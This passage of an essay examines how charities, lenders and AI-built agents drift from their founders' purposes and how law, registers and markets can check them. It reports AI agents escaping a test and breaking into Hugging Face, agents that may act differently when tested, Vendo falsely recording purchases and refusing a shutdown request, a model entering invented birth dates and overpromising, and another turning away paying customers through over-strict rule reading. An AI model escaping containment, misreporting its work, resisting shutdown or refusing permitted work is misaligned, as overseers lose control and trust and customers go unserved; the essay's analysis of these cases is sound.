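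Speed is a clearer advantage in testing. If an agent passes *n* independent tests without a departure, one can be 95% confident that *h* is below about 3/*n*. Showing that *h* is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 tests. An agent making ten decisions a minute would need three weeks, and a hundred copies could finish in five hours. The charity, at 50 decisions a day, would need about 24 years, by which time much of its staff would have changed. A founder can therefore measure faults in an agent that are too rare to measure in an institution. The result applies only to cases like those tested, and an agent that can tell it is being tested may behave differently afterwards.

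Correction can also be quick. A charity that discovers a bad habit has to retrain its testers district by district, and some will go back to the old way. A founder that controls its agents' computers can stop them all at once, change an instruction and restart them within minutes. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down the service it used for training. Restoring normal work took much longer. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

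A quick repair depends on good records. Knight's technicians could change the code on seven servers within minutes, but they didn't know which version was at fault, so they restored the wrong one. A founder needs records of which instructions and model each agent was using, what it did, and when its behavior changed. The agent shouldn't be able to edit these records, since a fault that affects its work may also affect how it reports that work.

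Some actions can't be undone. An agent can reopen a well that it closed by mistake, but it can't undo the harm to people who drank arsenic from a well it wrongly left open. Most of Knight's trades stood, even though everyone soon knew they were mistakes. A founder can make the agent wait before taking such actions, as The DAO's built-in delay made its attacker wait. If one in a thousand of the agent's 14,400 daily decisions is irreversible, a person would have about 14 a day to review, few enough to consider each one properly. The agent can make the rest at full speed while an automated reviewer checks them. Someone still has to decide which decisions count as irreversible, and leaving that to the agent would be unwise.

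## What the law can check

People outside an institution can also influence what it does. A state keeps a copy of a charity's purpose, state officials can take the charity's directors to court for ignoring that purpose, and a judge can change the purpose when it no longer makes sense. Nearly all of this depends on people whom the state can find and punish, and an AI-built agent may have no such people.

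### How the law holds a charity to its purpose

In the United States, a founder usually registers a charity by filing a short document with a state. It lists the charity's name, its purpose, and someone who will accept court papers. Most charities then report their finances and their directors' names every year. A villager who suspects that the wells charity has stopped visiting remote wells can look up what it is supposed to do and who is in charge.

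Directors have to give reasonable attention to the charity's affairs (the duty of care) and put its interests before their own (the duty of loyalty). Many lawyers add a duty to obey the charity's stated purpose. Courts rarely punish a director for an honest mistake, but a director who takes the charity's money may have to repay it personally.

A court can step in only if somebody brings a case. A company's shareholders can sue its directors, and so can the members of some charities. But most charities have no members, and courts usually turn away donors and the people the charity is meant to help, because otherwise too many people could sue. Bringing the case is therefore mostly the job of the state's attorney general, who represents the public. The most drastic remedy is dissolution, in which a court closes the institution and passes its assets to another with a similar purpose.

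New York used most of these powers against the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group founded there as a nonprofit. The state's attorney general sued in 2020, alleging that its leaders had spent its money on themselves, and asked the court to dissolve it. In 2022 the judge ruled out dissolution because the alleged wrongs had mainly harmed the group and its members, not the public. In 2024 a jury ordered Wayne LaPierre, who had run the group for three decades, to repay about $4.4 million. The case took more than three years and dealt with misused money, which is much easier to prove than a gradual change of purpose.

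Attorneys general also have few people for this work. A 2016 survey by the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School found about 355 full-time staff overseeing charities across all the states, and the country has more than a million charities. Attorneys general will probably never contact a charity that drifts without stealing anything.

### When a purpose stops working

A court can redirect a charitable gift whose purpose has become impossible, impractical or illegal. Many states now also allow this when the purpose has become wasteful. Under this doctrine, called cy-près, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible", the court looks for a new use close to what the founder wanted. Traditionally it also asks whether the founder had a broader charitable aim or cared only about the original plan.

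Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left $10,000 to turn public opinion against slavery and $2,000 to help people who had escaped it. The country abolished slavery while Jackson's relatives were fighting over the will. In 1867 the highest court in Massachusetts decided that the larger sum should go to educating freed people in the South and the smaller one to poor Black people in Boston.

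Courts are much less willing to act when a new use would merely be better. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares worth around $10 million to help the needy and support other good causes in Marin County, a rich suburb of San Francisco. The shares soon rose to several hundred million dollars, and the foundation in charge asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. The attorney general opposed the request, and in 1986 the court rejected it, because one can always spend charitable money more efficiently somewhere else. (The Barnes Foundation's trustees relied on a related rule, under which a court changes the means and leaves the purpose alone.)

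An AI-built agent can face a similar question. If the government lays pipes to every village, an agent that looks after wells might close itself down, test the pipes or start treating sick cattle. It could change its purpose in seconds, and might choose well. But Jackson's relatives and California's attorney general had the chance to argue against a change before it happened, and a judge had to give reasons. An agent's founder would have to arrange a similar check, perhaps by requiring the agent to submit any change of purpose to an outsider who also hears from someone opposed to the change.

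### OpenAI's nonprofit and its company

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, started in California in 2015 as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. Training large models cost far more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money. The company capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest ones, and the nonprofit was entitled to anything above the caps.

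In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees and investors objected, and Altman was back within five days.

The following year OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes how the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the plan for over a year together with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". Under pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a public purpose against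 profit. The restructuring removed the caps on returns and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the shares.

Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object on certain conditions. California's are in the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware's largely match them:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company has the same mission as the nonprofit. On questions of safety and security, its directors may consider only that mission and must ignore shareholders' profits.
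- A safety committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control.
- Senior staff of the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

These protections matter, and the nonprofit would probably have lost control of the business without the two attorneys general, but they have gaps. The nonprofit's right to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares, which the memorandum lets the nonprofit's board give up. The conditions require only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the company's board, and OpenAI had a year to arrange that. So the nonprofit's board, which is supposed to oversee the company, may consist largely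 of the company's own directors.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. The board tried once, in 2023, and the result supports Weissman's conclusion more than OpenAI's. An attorney general can preserve a board's legal right to dismiss a chief executive, but can't stop employees from threatening to leave if the board uses it.

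### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning the purpose he had given the money for.

According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo repeatedly told the jury, "You can't steal a charity." Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that OpenAI's side said it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that its lawyers also argued that Musk's donations had no conditions attached. Musk himself had proposed in 2018 to take control of OpenAI, either through a majority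 stake in a for-profit company or by merging it with Tesla.

The two sides disagree about what the purpose included. If it was only that advanced AI should benefit everyone, the wording is so broad that a company, or almost any other structure, could pursue it. But OpenAI's 2015 launch announcement also described its work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". If that was part of the purpose, OpenAI has clearly departed from it. Musk's case seems stronger on money than on the mission, whose text the attorneys general took care to preserve.

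No court has settled the question. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2026), the judge dismissed three of Musk's 26 original claims because he had no right to sue on the nonprofit's behalf. Those three claims sought to recover money for the nonprofit. Bonta had that right but declined to join the suit. His office did not see how the suit served the state's public interest, as Mathew reported in *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). The remaining claims went to trial in April 2026, and on May 18 the jury found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing. The jury's role was only advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims as "untimely", according to Fortune (2026).

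The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes Musk as saying that Altman and Brockman stole a charity and that "The only question is WHEN they did it!" He promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. As of late 2026, the verdict still stood.

Musk's "when" is a serious difficulty for anyone who sues over drift. The deadline usually runs from the day the plaintiff knew or should have known of the wrong, but gradual drift has no such day. Evidence is scarce early on, and a plaintiff who waits for more may miss the deadline. California gives its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust, which helps only if the attorney general wants to sue. According to the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, a coalition of nonprofits has asked Bonta to check whether OpenAI is keeping its promises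 in the memorandum, and to get an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the company sells shares to the public.

Bonta did sue OpenAI on November 16, 2026, but over alleged cybersecurity failures. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 agents took part over two and a half days, and OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but disclosed only 27 publicly. The suit names both the nonprofit and the company and relies on consumer-protection and public-nuisance law, which apply regardless of what an organization's founders wanted.

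California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, which OpenAI takes in about every four minutes. The court could count many more, for example one for each customer it finds OpenAI misled. But the orders California wants, which would require OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, probably matter more than the fines.

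### Whom to sue when an agent goes wrong

The Hugging Face case was fairly easy in one respect, because OpenAI owned and controlled the agents. Even so, according to KQED, OpenAI didn't connect the intrusion to its own testing until days after Hugging Face had stopped it.

Suppose instead that an AI founder sets up an agent to look after wells, and the agent starts a copy of itself in each of 40 districts. One copy declares a well safe when its water contains dangerous levels of arsenic. A villager who falls ill can't sue the copy, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing. It may have stopped running months ago. If it is still running, shutting it down won't deter the other 39, which may have the same fault. The villager could look for a person behind the agents, but an AI system set up the first one, and there may be no record of whether anyone asked it to, or who.

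Edward Thurlow, an 18th-century English judge, reputedly complained that corporations have no bodies to punish and no souls to condemn. Courts got around this partly by punishing the people inside corporations, but the wells agent has no people inside it to punish.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults a model from another company and sends out small, cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home has been using a defense contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. It isn't clear how many agents there were, since the assistant and its 17 copies could count as one agent or as 18.

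Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an agent's action to a responsible person, from "thick" identity, which identifies a lasting agent with stable goals of its own. A court needs thin identity to make a person pay and thick identity to impose a penalty that will change an agent's behavior, because penalizing the wrong agent deters nobody.

Blycha and colleagues explain that existing technical standards can confirm that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but can't establish who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that permission was legally valid. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt applies the law and economics of agency to AI and finds that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work badly on agents whose decisions are hard to interpret and which act very fast and in very large numbers.

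Charity law protects a charity's purpose itself, so Jennings could protect OpenAI's mission without showing that anyone had suffered harm. No official has the job of protecting an AI-built agent's purpose, and this difference matters more for drift. If the agent stops testing remote wells, a court will probably not intervene until somebody drinks water containing arsenic, and perhaps not even then, since nobody had a legal duty to test those wells.

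The simplest answer is to put the agent inside an ordinary charity, whose directors would then be responsible for it. An AI founder would need people for this, because Delaware, for example, requires corporate directors to be human. The directors would also have to understand what the agent was doing, or they would be responsible for it in name only.

### Making people pay

Courts and legislatures have so far preferred to hold people and companies responsible for their AI systems. In a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about discounted fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously.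 Bonta took the same view when he announced the suit against OpenAI, saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, 2026).

An agent's unpredictability may not be much of an excuse for whoever deploys it, either. Blycha and colleagues argue that agents have exceeded their instructions often enough that anyone deploying one should expect it. Legal liability generally depends more on whether someone could have foreseen that kind of harm than on exactly how it happened.

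Liability would give people a reason to demand that the agents their AI systems build have stop commands and keep good records. An AI founder may have no reason of its own to provide these. The best objection is that the person who pays often couldn't have prevented the harm. Arbel and colleagues ask what would happen if an employee went on a murderous rampage and only Walmart, never the employee, were liable. Walmart can screen and supervise its staff, but only the employee knows what he is planning. People who use AI agents are in Walmart's position, and watching every decision would cost more than the agent saves. They may also be bankrupt, abroad or dead, which is likely enough after thirty years.

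### Companies run by AI

Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to act on agents directly. They propose the "A-corp", a company that has human owners and AI managers and can own property, sign contracts and be sued. The human owners provide thin identity. They give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other agents. Any action taken with the certificate counts as the company's, however many copies of an agent were involved, and the law ignores anything done without it.

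Thick identity is supposed to emerge by itself. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp owns both. Its managers will want to share control only with agents that have the same goals, and A-corps that share it carelessly will lose their resources and disappear. The survivors will have stable goals and resources to lose, so they will respond to fines.

A fine can deter an A-corp only up to the value of what it owns. Suppose a precaution costs *c*, and that without it there is a probability *p* that the A-corp causes harm *L* and has to pay for it. If its assets are *A*, it gains by taking the precaution only when

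$$p\times\min(L,A)>c.$$

Suppose a $2,000 precaution would prevent a 10% chance of causing $1 million in harm. An A-corp with $1 million would pay for it, because its expected loss without the precaution is $100,000. An A-corp with only $5,000 to lose has an expected loss of $500, so it would skip the precaution. It would need at least $20,000 in assets for the precaution to be worthwhile. The law could require minimum assets or insurance, as it does for drivers.

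The more basic objection is that an A-corp has no particular connection to its founder's purpose. Arbel and colleagues expect its goals to match those of its top AI managers. If the managers have drifted, they will choose other agents that share the drifted goal and will have property to pursue it with. An A-corp might obey the law and still be very hard to bring back to its founder's purpose.

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognizing AI systems as legal persons. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors or officers, and would make their owners or users responsible for harm the systems cause. Legislators in Missouri and Oklahoma have introduced bills against AI personhood too. In an A-corp, the legal person is the company, not the AI, so a ban on AI personhood alone might not stop it, but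 Ohio's proposed ban on AI officers probably would.

### Agents that obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design agents to refuse illegal orders, much as a decent employee would. The law would give these agents duties but no rights, so nobody would have to decide whether they are persons. This approach doesn't depend on finding the culprit afterwards, and it would still work if the human founder had died.

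It is hard to get agents to follow the law reliably. Mythos 5 found excuses for attacks that it said would hurt a real person, and a model that can do that can presumably find a legal argument too. Laws also often use words like "reasonable", which an agent could gradually reinterpret, as a charity's trustees might.

Even perfect obedience to the law would do little to prevent most drift. An agent that stops testing remote wells, or spends its budget on polished reports, may not break any law. Human law also assumes that the people who make and apply it are mostly outside the control of those who must obey it. *Superintelligence and Law* questions whether this will last, because it expects AI agents to use contracts and courts for their own ends, and eventually to help write, interpret and enforce the law. An agent that obeyed the law would then partly be obeying rules that other AI systems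 wrote, so legal obedience would be a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

### A register of agents

Blycha and colleagues would start with a public register that lists each AI system as a legal object, a kind of property, tied to at least one identified person or company. A machine-readable legal document would state what the agent may do. Software would check each action against that document and the current law before allowing it, and the responsible person could revoke the agent's authority. They count an agent made by another agent, including a copy, as an AI agent like any other.

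The most worrying agents will not be on the register, such as one that has copied itself onto a stranger's computer or one that a criminal runs. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the system as one of its limits, and suggest that organizations admit only registered agents. That could work for an agent that needs a bank account or a laboratory, but less well for one that needs only a computer.

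For ordinary agents, though, a register looks like the most useful of these remedies against drift, and it doesn't require anyone to decide what an agent is. The wells charity's entry in a state's files preserves the charity's original purpose and names somebody to complain to. An agent's entry could do the same and also name the agent or person that created it. Copies that exist for only a few minutes could share their parent's entry. Somebody would still have to compare each agent's conduct with its entry, and 355 people cannot do that for millions of agents.

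### The pressure to be like everyone else

The law can also push an institution away from its founder's purpose. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations in the same field become so similar, even when this doesn't make them more efficient. They described three pressures. Governments and funders impose requirements. When organizations are unsure what to do, they copy others that seem successful. And professionals who trained in the same places bring the same ideas to different organizations.

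Some of their examples involve founders who had set out to be different. Free schools rejected hierarchy but needed a "principal" because the district superintendent expected to deal with one. Neighborhood groups committed to participatory democracy developed hierarchies to win support from donors who had hierarchies themselves. These groups had to look like other organizations to survive, though nobody asked them to abandon their purpose.

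OpenAI's agreement with California creates some of this pressure. Besides protecting the company's mission, it requires a majority of independent directors on the board and separate committees for audit, pay and nominations. These rules are sensible, and almost any large American company has them. They also bring in directors and lawyers who learned their jobs at such companies and may find it natural to run OpenAI like one.

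An AI-built agent without donors, licenses or a profession would avoid much of this pressure. If its founder wanted remote wells tested first, no consultant would tell it that other charities concentrate on villages. So this common cause of drift should be weaker in such an agent than in a charity.

AI-built agents still face some pressure to conform, because a few companies train most of the models they run on. Those companies face many of the same regulators and lawsuits, so their models may well come to share the same habits. Coding agents already abandon instructions that conflict with their trained values more readily than instructions that agree with those values. Charities conform one at a time, over years, and some resist. But if a developer responds to a lawsuit by making its next model more cautious about contaminated sites, every agent that switches to that model could, in the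 same week, become reluctant to visit polluted wells.

The outsiders who make charities alike also notice when one goes wrong. A donor who insists on a standard annual report will see if the number of remote wells in it falls to zero. A founder could keep the report and drop the outsiders' other requirements by giving an auditor access to the agent's records and the power to stop it, but no say in which wells it tests first.

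## What markets and money can check

Donors can restrain a charity by giving their money to someone else, without having to search for problems as an auditor does. Customers and lenders can do the same to a firm. The threat of losing money stops some failures early, but it also gives an institution a reason to become whatever the people with money prefer, which is a common cause of drift. An AI-built agent may need far less money than a charity, so it could escape both effects.

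### Why small loans grow

The founders of microfinance wanted to lend to people too poor for ordinary banks, but small loans are expensive to make. A loan officer spends about as long on a $100 loan as on a $1,000 one. Suppose each loan costs *c* to arrange and collect, and that borrowed funds and bad debts cost the lender a fraction *f* of the amount lent. On a one-year loan of size *L*, the lender breaks even only at an interest rate of at least

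$$f+\frac{c}{L}.$$

If *f* is 10% and *c* is $20, that comes to 30% on a $100 loan and 12% on a $1,000 loan. Donors can cover the difference. When they stop, or investors who want a return replace them, the lender has to charge poor borrowers more, cut its costs, or find people who want larger loans.

The last of these is the drift toward wealthier clients that Yunus complained about. Grimes and colleagues cite a study by Julie Battilana and Silvia Dorado in which people in microfinance organizations switched fairly easily between a banker's priorities and a development worker's.

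Researchers usually measure this drift by the average loan, often divided by national income per person to compare countries. Lenders report loan sizes in their accounts, whereas finding out how poor the borrowers are takes a survey. But the average can also rise without drift. Reliable borrowers qualify for bigger loans as their businesses grow, and a lender may take on some richer clients to pay for serving the poor ones. If a lender has 1,000 loans of $100 and adds 100 of $2,000, its average loan rises from $100 to about $273, though it serves as many poor people as before.

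The measure can also miss drift. Compartamos, a Mexican lender that began as a charity, sold about 30% of its shares in 2007 for around $450 million. Its loans were still small, but borrowers were paying roughly 100% a year, including tax. Yunus thought it had become the kind of moneylender that microfinance was supposed to replace.

The evidence is mixed. In 2007 Robert Cull, Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch examined 124 lenders in 49 countries. Among those that lent to individuals, the larger ones reached fewer poor people and fewer women, but this pattern was weaker among lenders that worked through groups of borrowers. In 2010 Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm looked at 379 lenders in 74 countries and found no general rise in average loan size. Higher profits went with larger loans, but so did higher costs, so a lender that kept its costs down could keep lending to the poor. This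 fits the formula, because a smaller *c* matters most when *L* is small. Lenders do seem to face pressure to move away from poor borrowers, but many resist it.

Loss of funding has also stopped some bad lending. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, lenders expanded very fast in the late 2000s, and newspapers linked harsh debt collection to suicides. In October 2010 the state government restricted collections, and most borrowers stopped repaying. Banks then cut off credit to the lenders, which hurt careful lenders along with careless ones.

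### What a sale shows

A sale shows that somebody with money thought the product was worth its price. If an institution keeps covering its costs for years, enough people must have kept thinking so. This is good evidence that the institution still serves its founder's purpose if the buyers are the people the founder wanted to serve and they can judge what they are getting, as a bakery's customers can by tasting the bread.

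The wells charity is in a much worse position. The villagers who need it most can't afford to pay, and the donors who do pay live somewhere else. Neither group can taste arsenic. The effect of money on the charity depends on what goes wrong:

| Change at the charity | Its costs | Its donations | Effect of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| It loses samples, so reports arrive late | Same | Fall | Discourages the change |
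| It stops testing remote wells | Fall | Same | Rewards the change |
| It starts testing donors' swimming pools | Rise | Rise more | Rewards the change |

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* gives profit and loss a more limited role than economists often do. Gwern starts by asking why firms run internally by command if markets are so good at allocating resources, a puzzle associated with the economist Ronald Coase. The economist Herbert Simon imagined a Martian looking through a telescope that showed firms as green areas and market trades as red lines between them. The Martian would see mostly green and might wonder why anyone called this a market economy.

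Gwern's explanation has two levels. Planning inside a firm is quick and uses information well, but its assumptions can be wrong in any direction. Profit, loss and bankruptcy are slow and wasteful, but they check that planning because a firm can't avoid them by argument. For example, a retailer that plans millions of deliveries with excellent software but a bad forecast will eventually lose money.

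The outer test works best for a founder who wanted profits, because it then measures the purpose itself. For any other founder, it measures whether the institution can survive. It is also very slow compared with an AI agent. At the earlier rate of ten decisions a minute, an agent makes over five million decisions between one set of annual accounts and the next.

Patel uses the same account in *What fully automated firms will look like*. Firms exist partly because dealing with outsiders is costly, and they grow when internal dealings get cheaper. Patel therefore expects AI firms to become much larger, and warns that a very large one's internal planning may lose touch with the market. Its shareholders, who would know far less than its AI managers, would have to rely on the profit figure. If the managers also keep the accounts, this outside check depends on the accuracy of their bookkeeping.

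### How long the money lasts

An AI-built agent needs computing power where a charity needs wages. If its income stops, it can continue for

$$\frac{\text{reserves}}{\text{yearly spending}-\text{yearly income}}$$

years. Suppose a founder gives the wells agent $550,000 and never looks at it again. Vans and laboratories cost $50,000 a year and computing costs $5,000, so the money lasts ten years. If the agent gradually stops testing and only writes reports, the money lasts 110 years. The budget gives the drifted agent eleven times as long to live as the faithful one.

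An agent that rents its computers faces one regular outside check, because the company that owns them will switch the agent off if nobody pays. The company has no reason to ask whether anyone tested the remote wells. A donor who funds the agent one year at a time could ask, and this would restore a real check if the donor knows what to look for.

The agent might also earn its own income, perhaps by selling certificates to hotels that want to advertise clean water. Customers could then leave if its tests were unreliable. But the agent would have a reason to test hotel wells before village ones. It could start doing so without being greedy, just by repeating what had worked before, as the customer-service agent did with refunds. A few years of hotel work could affect the wells agent much as investors affect a microfinance lender.

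Computing isn't always cheap compared with what an agent earns, either. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by having them run businesses, opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026 under an AI manager called Mona. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café usually makes fewer than ten sales a day. On many days, the model costs at least as much to run as the café takes in.

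### Claudius and the tungsten cubes

Andon Labs had started with a smaller experiment. In *Project Vend* (2025), it and Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, which they called Claudius, could search the web, set prices and talk to customers. Its instructions, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It still lost money, and Anthropic's employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

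According to Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025), the company switched to newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including records of what it had paid for its stock. The shop then expanded to New York and London and largely stopped having weeks with a loss. The most useful changes were routine procedures, such as making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic describes this as rediscovering that bureaucracy matters.

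They also gave Claudius a boss, an AI agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

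The model had instructions to make a profit, but its habits inclined it to be generous. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. Roughly the reverse happened in microfinance, where lenders became less generous because they needed money. The financial losses revealed the model's problem, as Gwern's account would predict for a business whose purpose is profit.

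Customers had no reason to correct it, since they were getting cheap tungsten. The corrections came from people who knew something the agents didn't or had authority over them:

- Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January. An employee told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures, and Cash canceled it.
- Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. A colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone.
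- After a confused vote on what to call the new boss, Claudius announced that an employee named Mihir had become the actual chief executive. The people overseeing the project put Cash back in charge.

Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* later tried the system in their own office. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), they manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt. Bankruptcy ended the losses only after the stock was gone.

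### A shop, a café and fifteen start-ups

*Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) describes seven vending machines whose agents made all the business decisions and could pay the company for physical help. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, said in June 2026 that people could hardly do better than the agent at Anthropic's office. He also said that the agents do worse as the business gets more complicated. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 journalists placed orders with an agent called Vendo. It refused to buy firearms and saw through a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But it lost track of several orders. It also recorded items as bought when they weren't, so an owner who read only its records would have thought the job was going well. It then bought everything the night before the deadline.

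Vendo also refused when a journalist told it to shut itself down and hand over to a human. That may have been right, since a customer probably shouldn't be able to close a shop. But a founder would want to know whether the agent would also refuse the owner.

Mona had a budget of about $21,000 for its café and was told to make a profit, be friendly, and work out the details. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the café took in $5,700 in its first month or so and spent more than $16,000. Some of the spending was for setup, but Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee said Mona forgot what it had already ordered because the model's context window was limited.

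In San Francisco, an agent called Luna runs a shop whose workers are legally employees of Andon Labs. In August 2026, Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) says that people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. A month later, Slashdot linked to a visitor's account that described the shop as having no customers and losing money fast.

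The café was still open in November despite its losses. Andon Labs learns something from a failing café, so it has a reason to keep funding it. An ordinary owner would presumably have closed it or changed the manager. Any agent can survive losses in the same way if its founder has money and some other reason to continue.

Simulated businesses appear to do much better. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs an imaginary vending machine for a year, starting with $500. Suppliers may try to cheat it, and the run ends early if it fails to pay a $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. GPT-6 Astra finished with about $15,500 on average over five runs and Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. According to the prompt, only the model's bank balance counts, so these results show that an agent can keep pursuing money for a simulated year, but not that it would keep pursuing anything else while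 it needed money.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, required models to invent real businesses. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Each business had a bank account, a debit card and the ability to start subagents. The models couldn't contact strangers to sell to them, and they had to deliver within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money, even without counting the cost of computing.

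| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first without selling anything. It spent little on advertising, asked for human help 21 times, and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor who was available in time. Neon was more independent, but it twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date.

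Three days is too short to judge a business, and five businesses per model is a small sample. Still, the ranking shows that a profit figure reveals little about conduct. An owner who saw only the average losses would prefer the model that did almost nothing and would not know which model had lied on a form.

### Steel for robots, robots for steel

These businesses at least needed human customers. Scott Alexander imagined an economy without them in *Ascended Economy?*, a Slate Star Codex blog post that he labels as speculation. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support families, its boss wants a yacht, and its customers drive children to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor, the workers and the boss with machines, each time to increase profit. An investment fund run by software buys the shares.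 The batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials for other automated companies, and the economy keeps growing without serving any people.

In the simplest version, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other forever, whether or not anybody else wanted steel or robots.

Alexander raises the best objections himself. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones sold to companies that sold to people, so each exists because of some human demand further along the chain. Nobody demands a closed loop, so nobody would pay to build one except by accident. People would presumably also remain the final shareholders, even if they owned their shares through many layers of funds. A reader added that billions of consumers can't be replaced quickly, and that the economy can change only as fast as people put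 AI systems in charge.

Each robot in the loop must mine more steel than it took to build, and the companies also need electricity, land and computer chips. If the sellers of those want money, the loop needs outside customers. It can do without them only if it includes a supplier of everything it uses.

Accidents do happen on a small scale. Alexander mentions a book about fly genetics whose price rose above $20 million in 2011 because two sellers' programs were reacting to each other. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round multiplied the price by about 1.27, which takes a $100 book to $20 million in about 51 rounds. Nobody bought the book at that price. The programs could keep raising the price without a sale only because displaying a price costs nothing.

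A long chain of companies is the more serious worry. If each of a hundred companies between a mine and a human customer meets 99% of the next one's needs, the mine meets only about 37% of the customer's needs (0.99¹⁰⁰). This is Williamson's control loss again, in a market. Markets may limit it better than hierarchies do, because a company that serves its buyer badly can lose the buyer, but each buyer checks only its own supplier.

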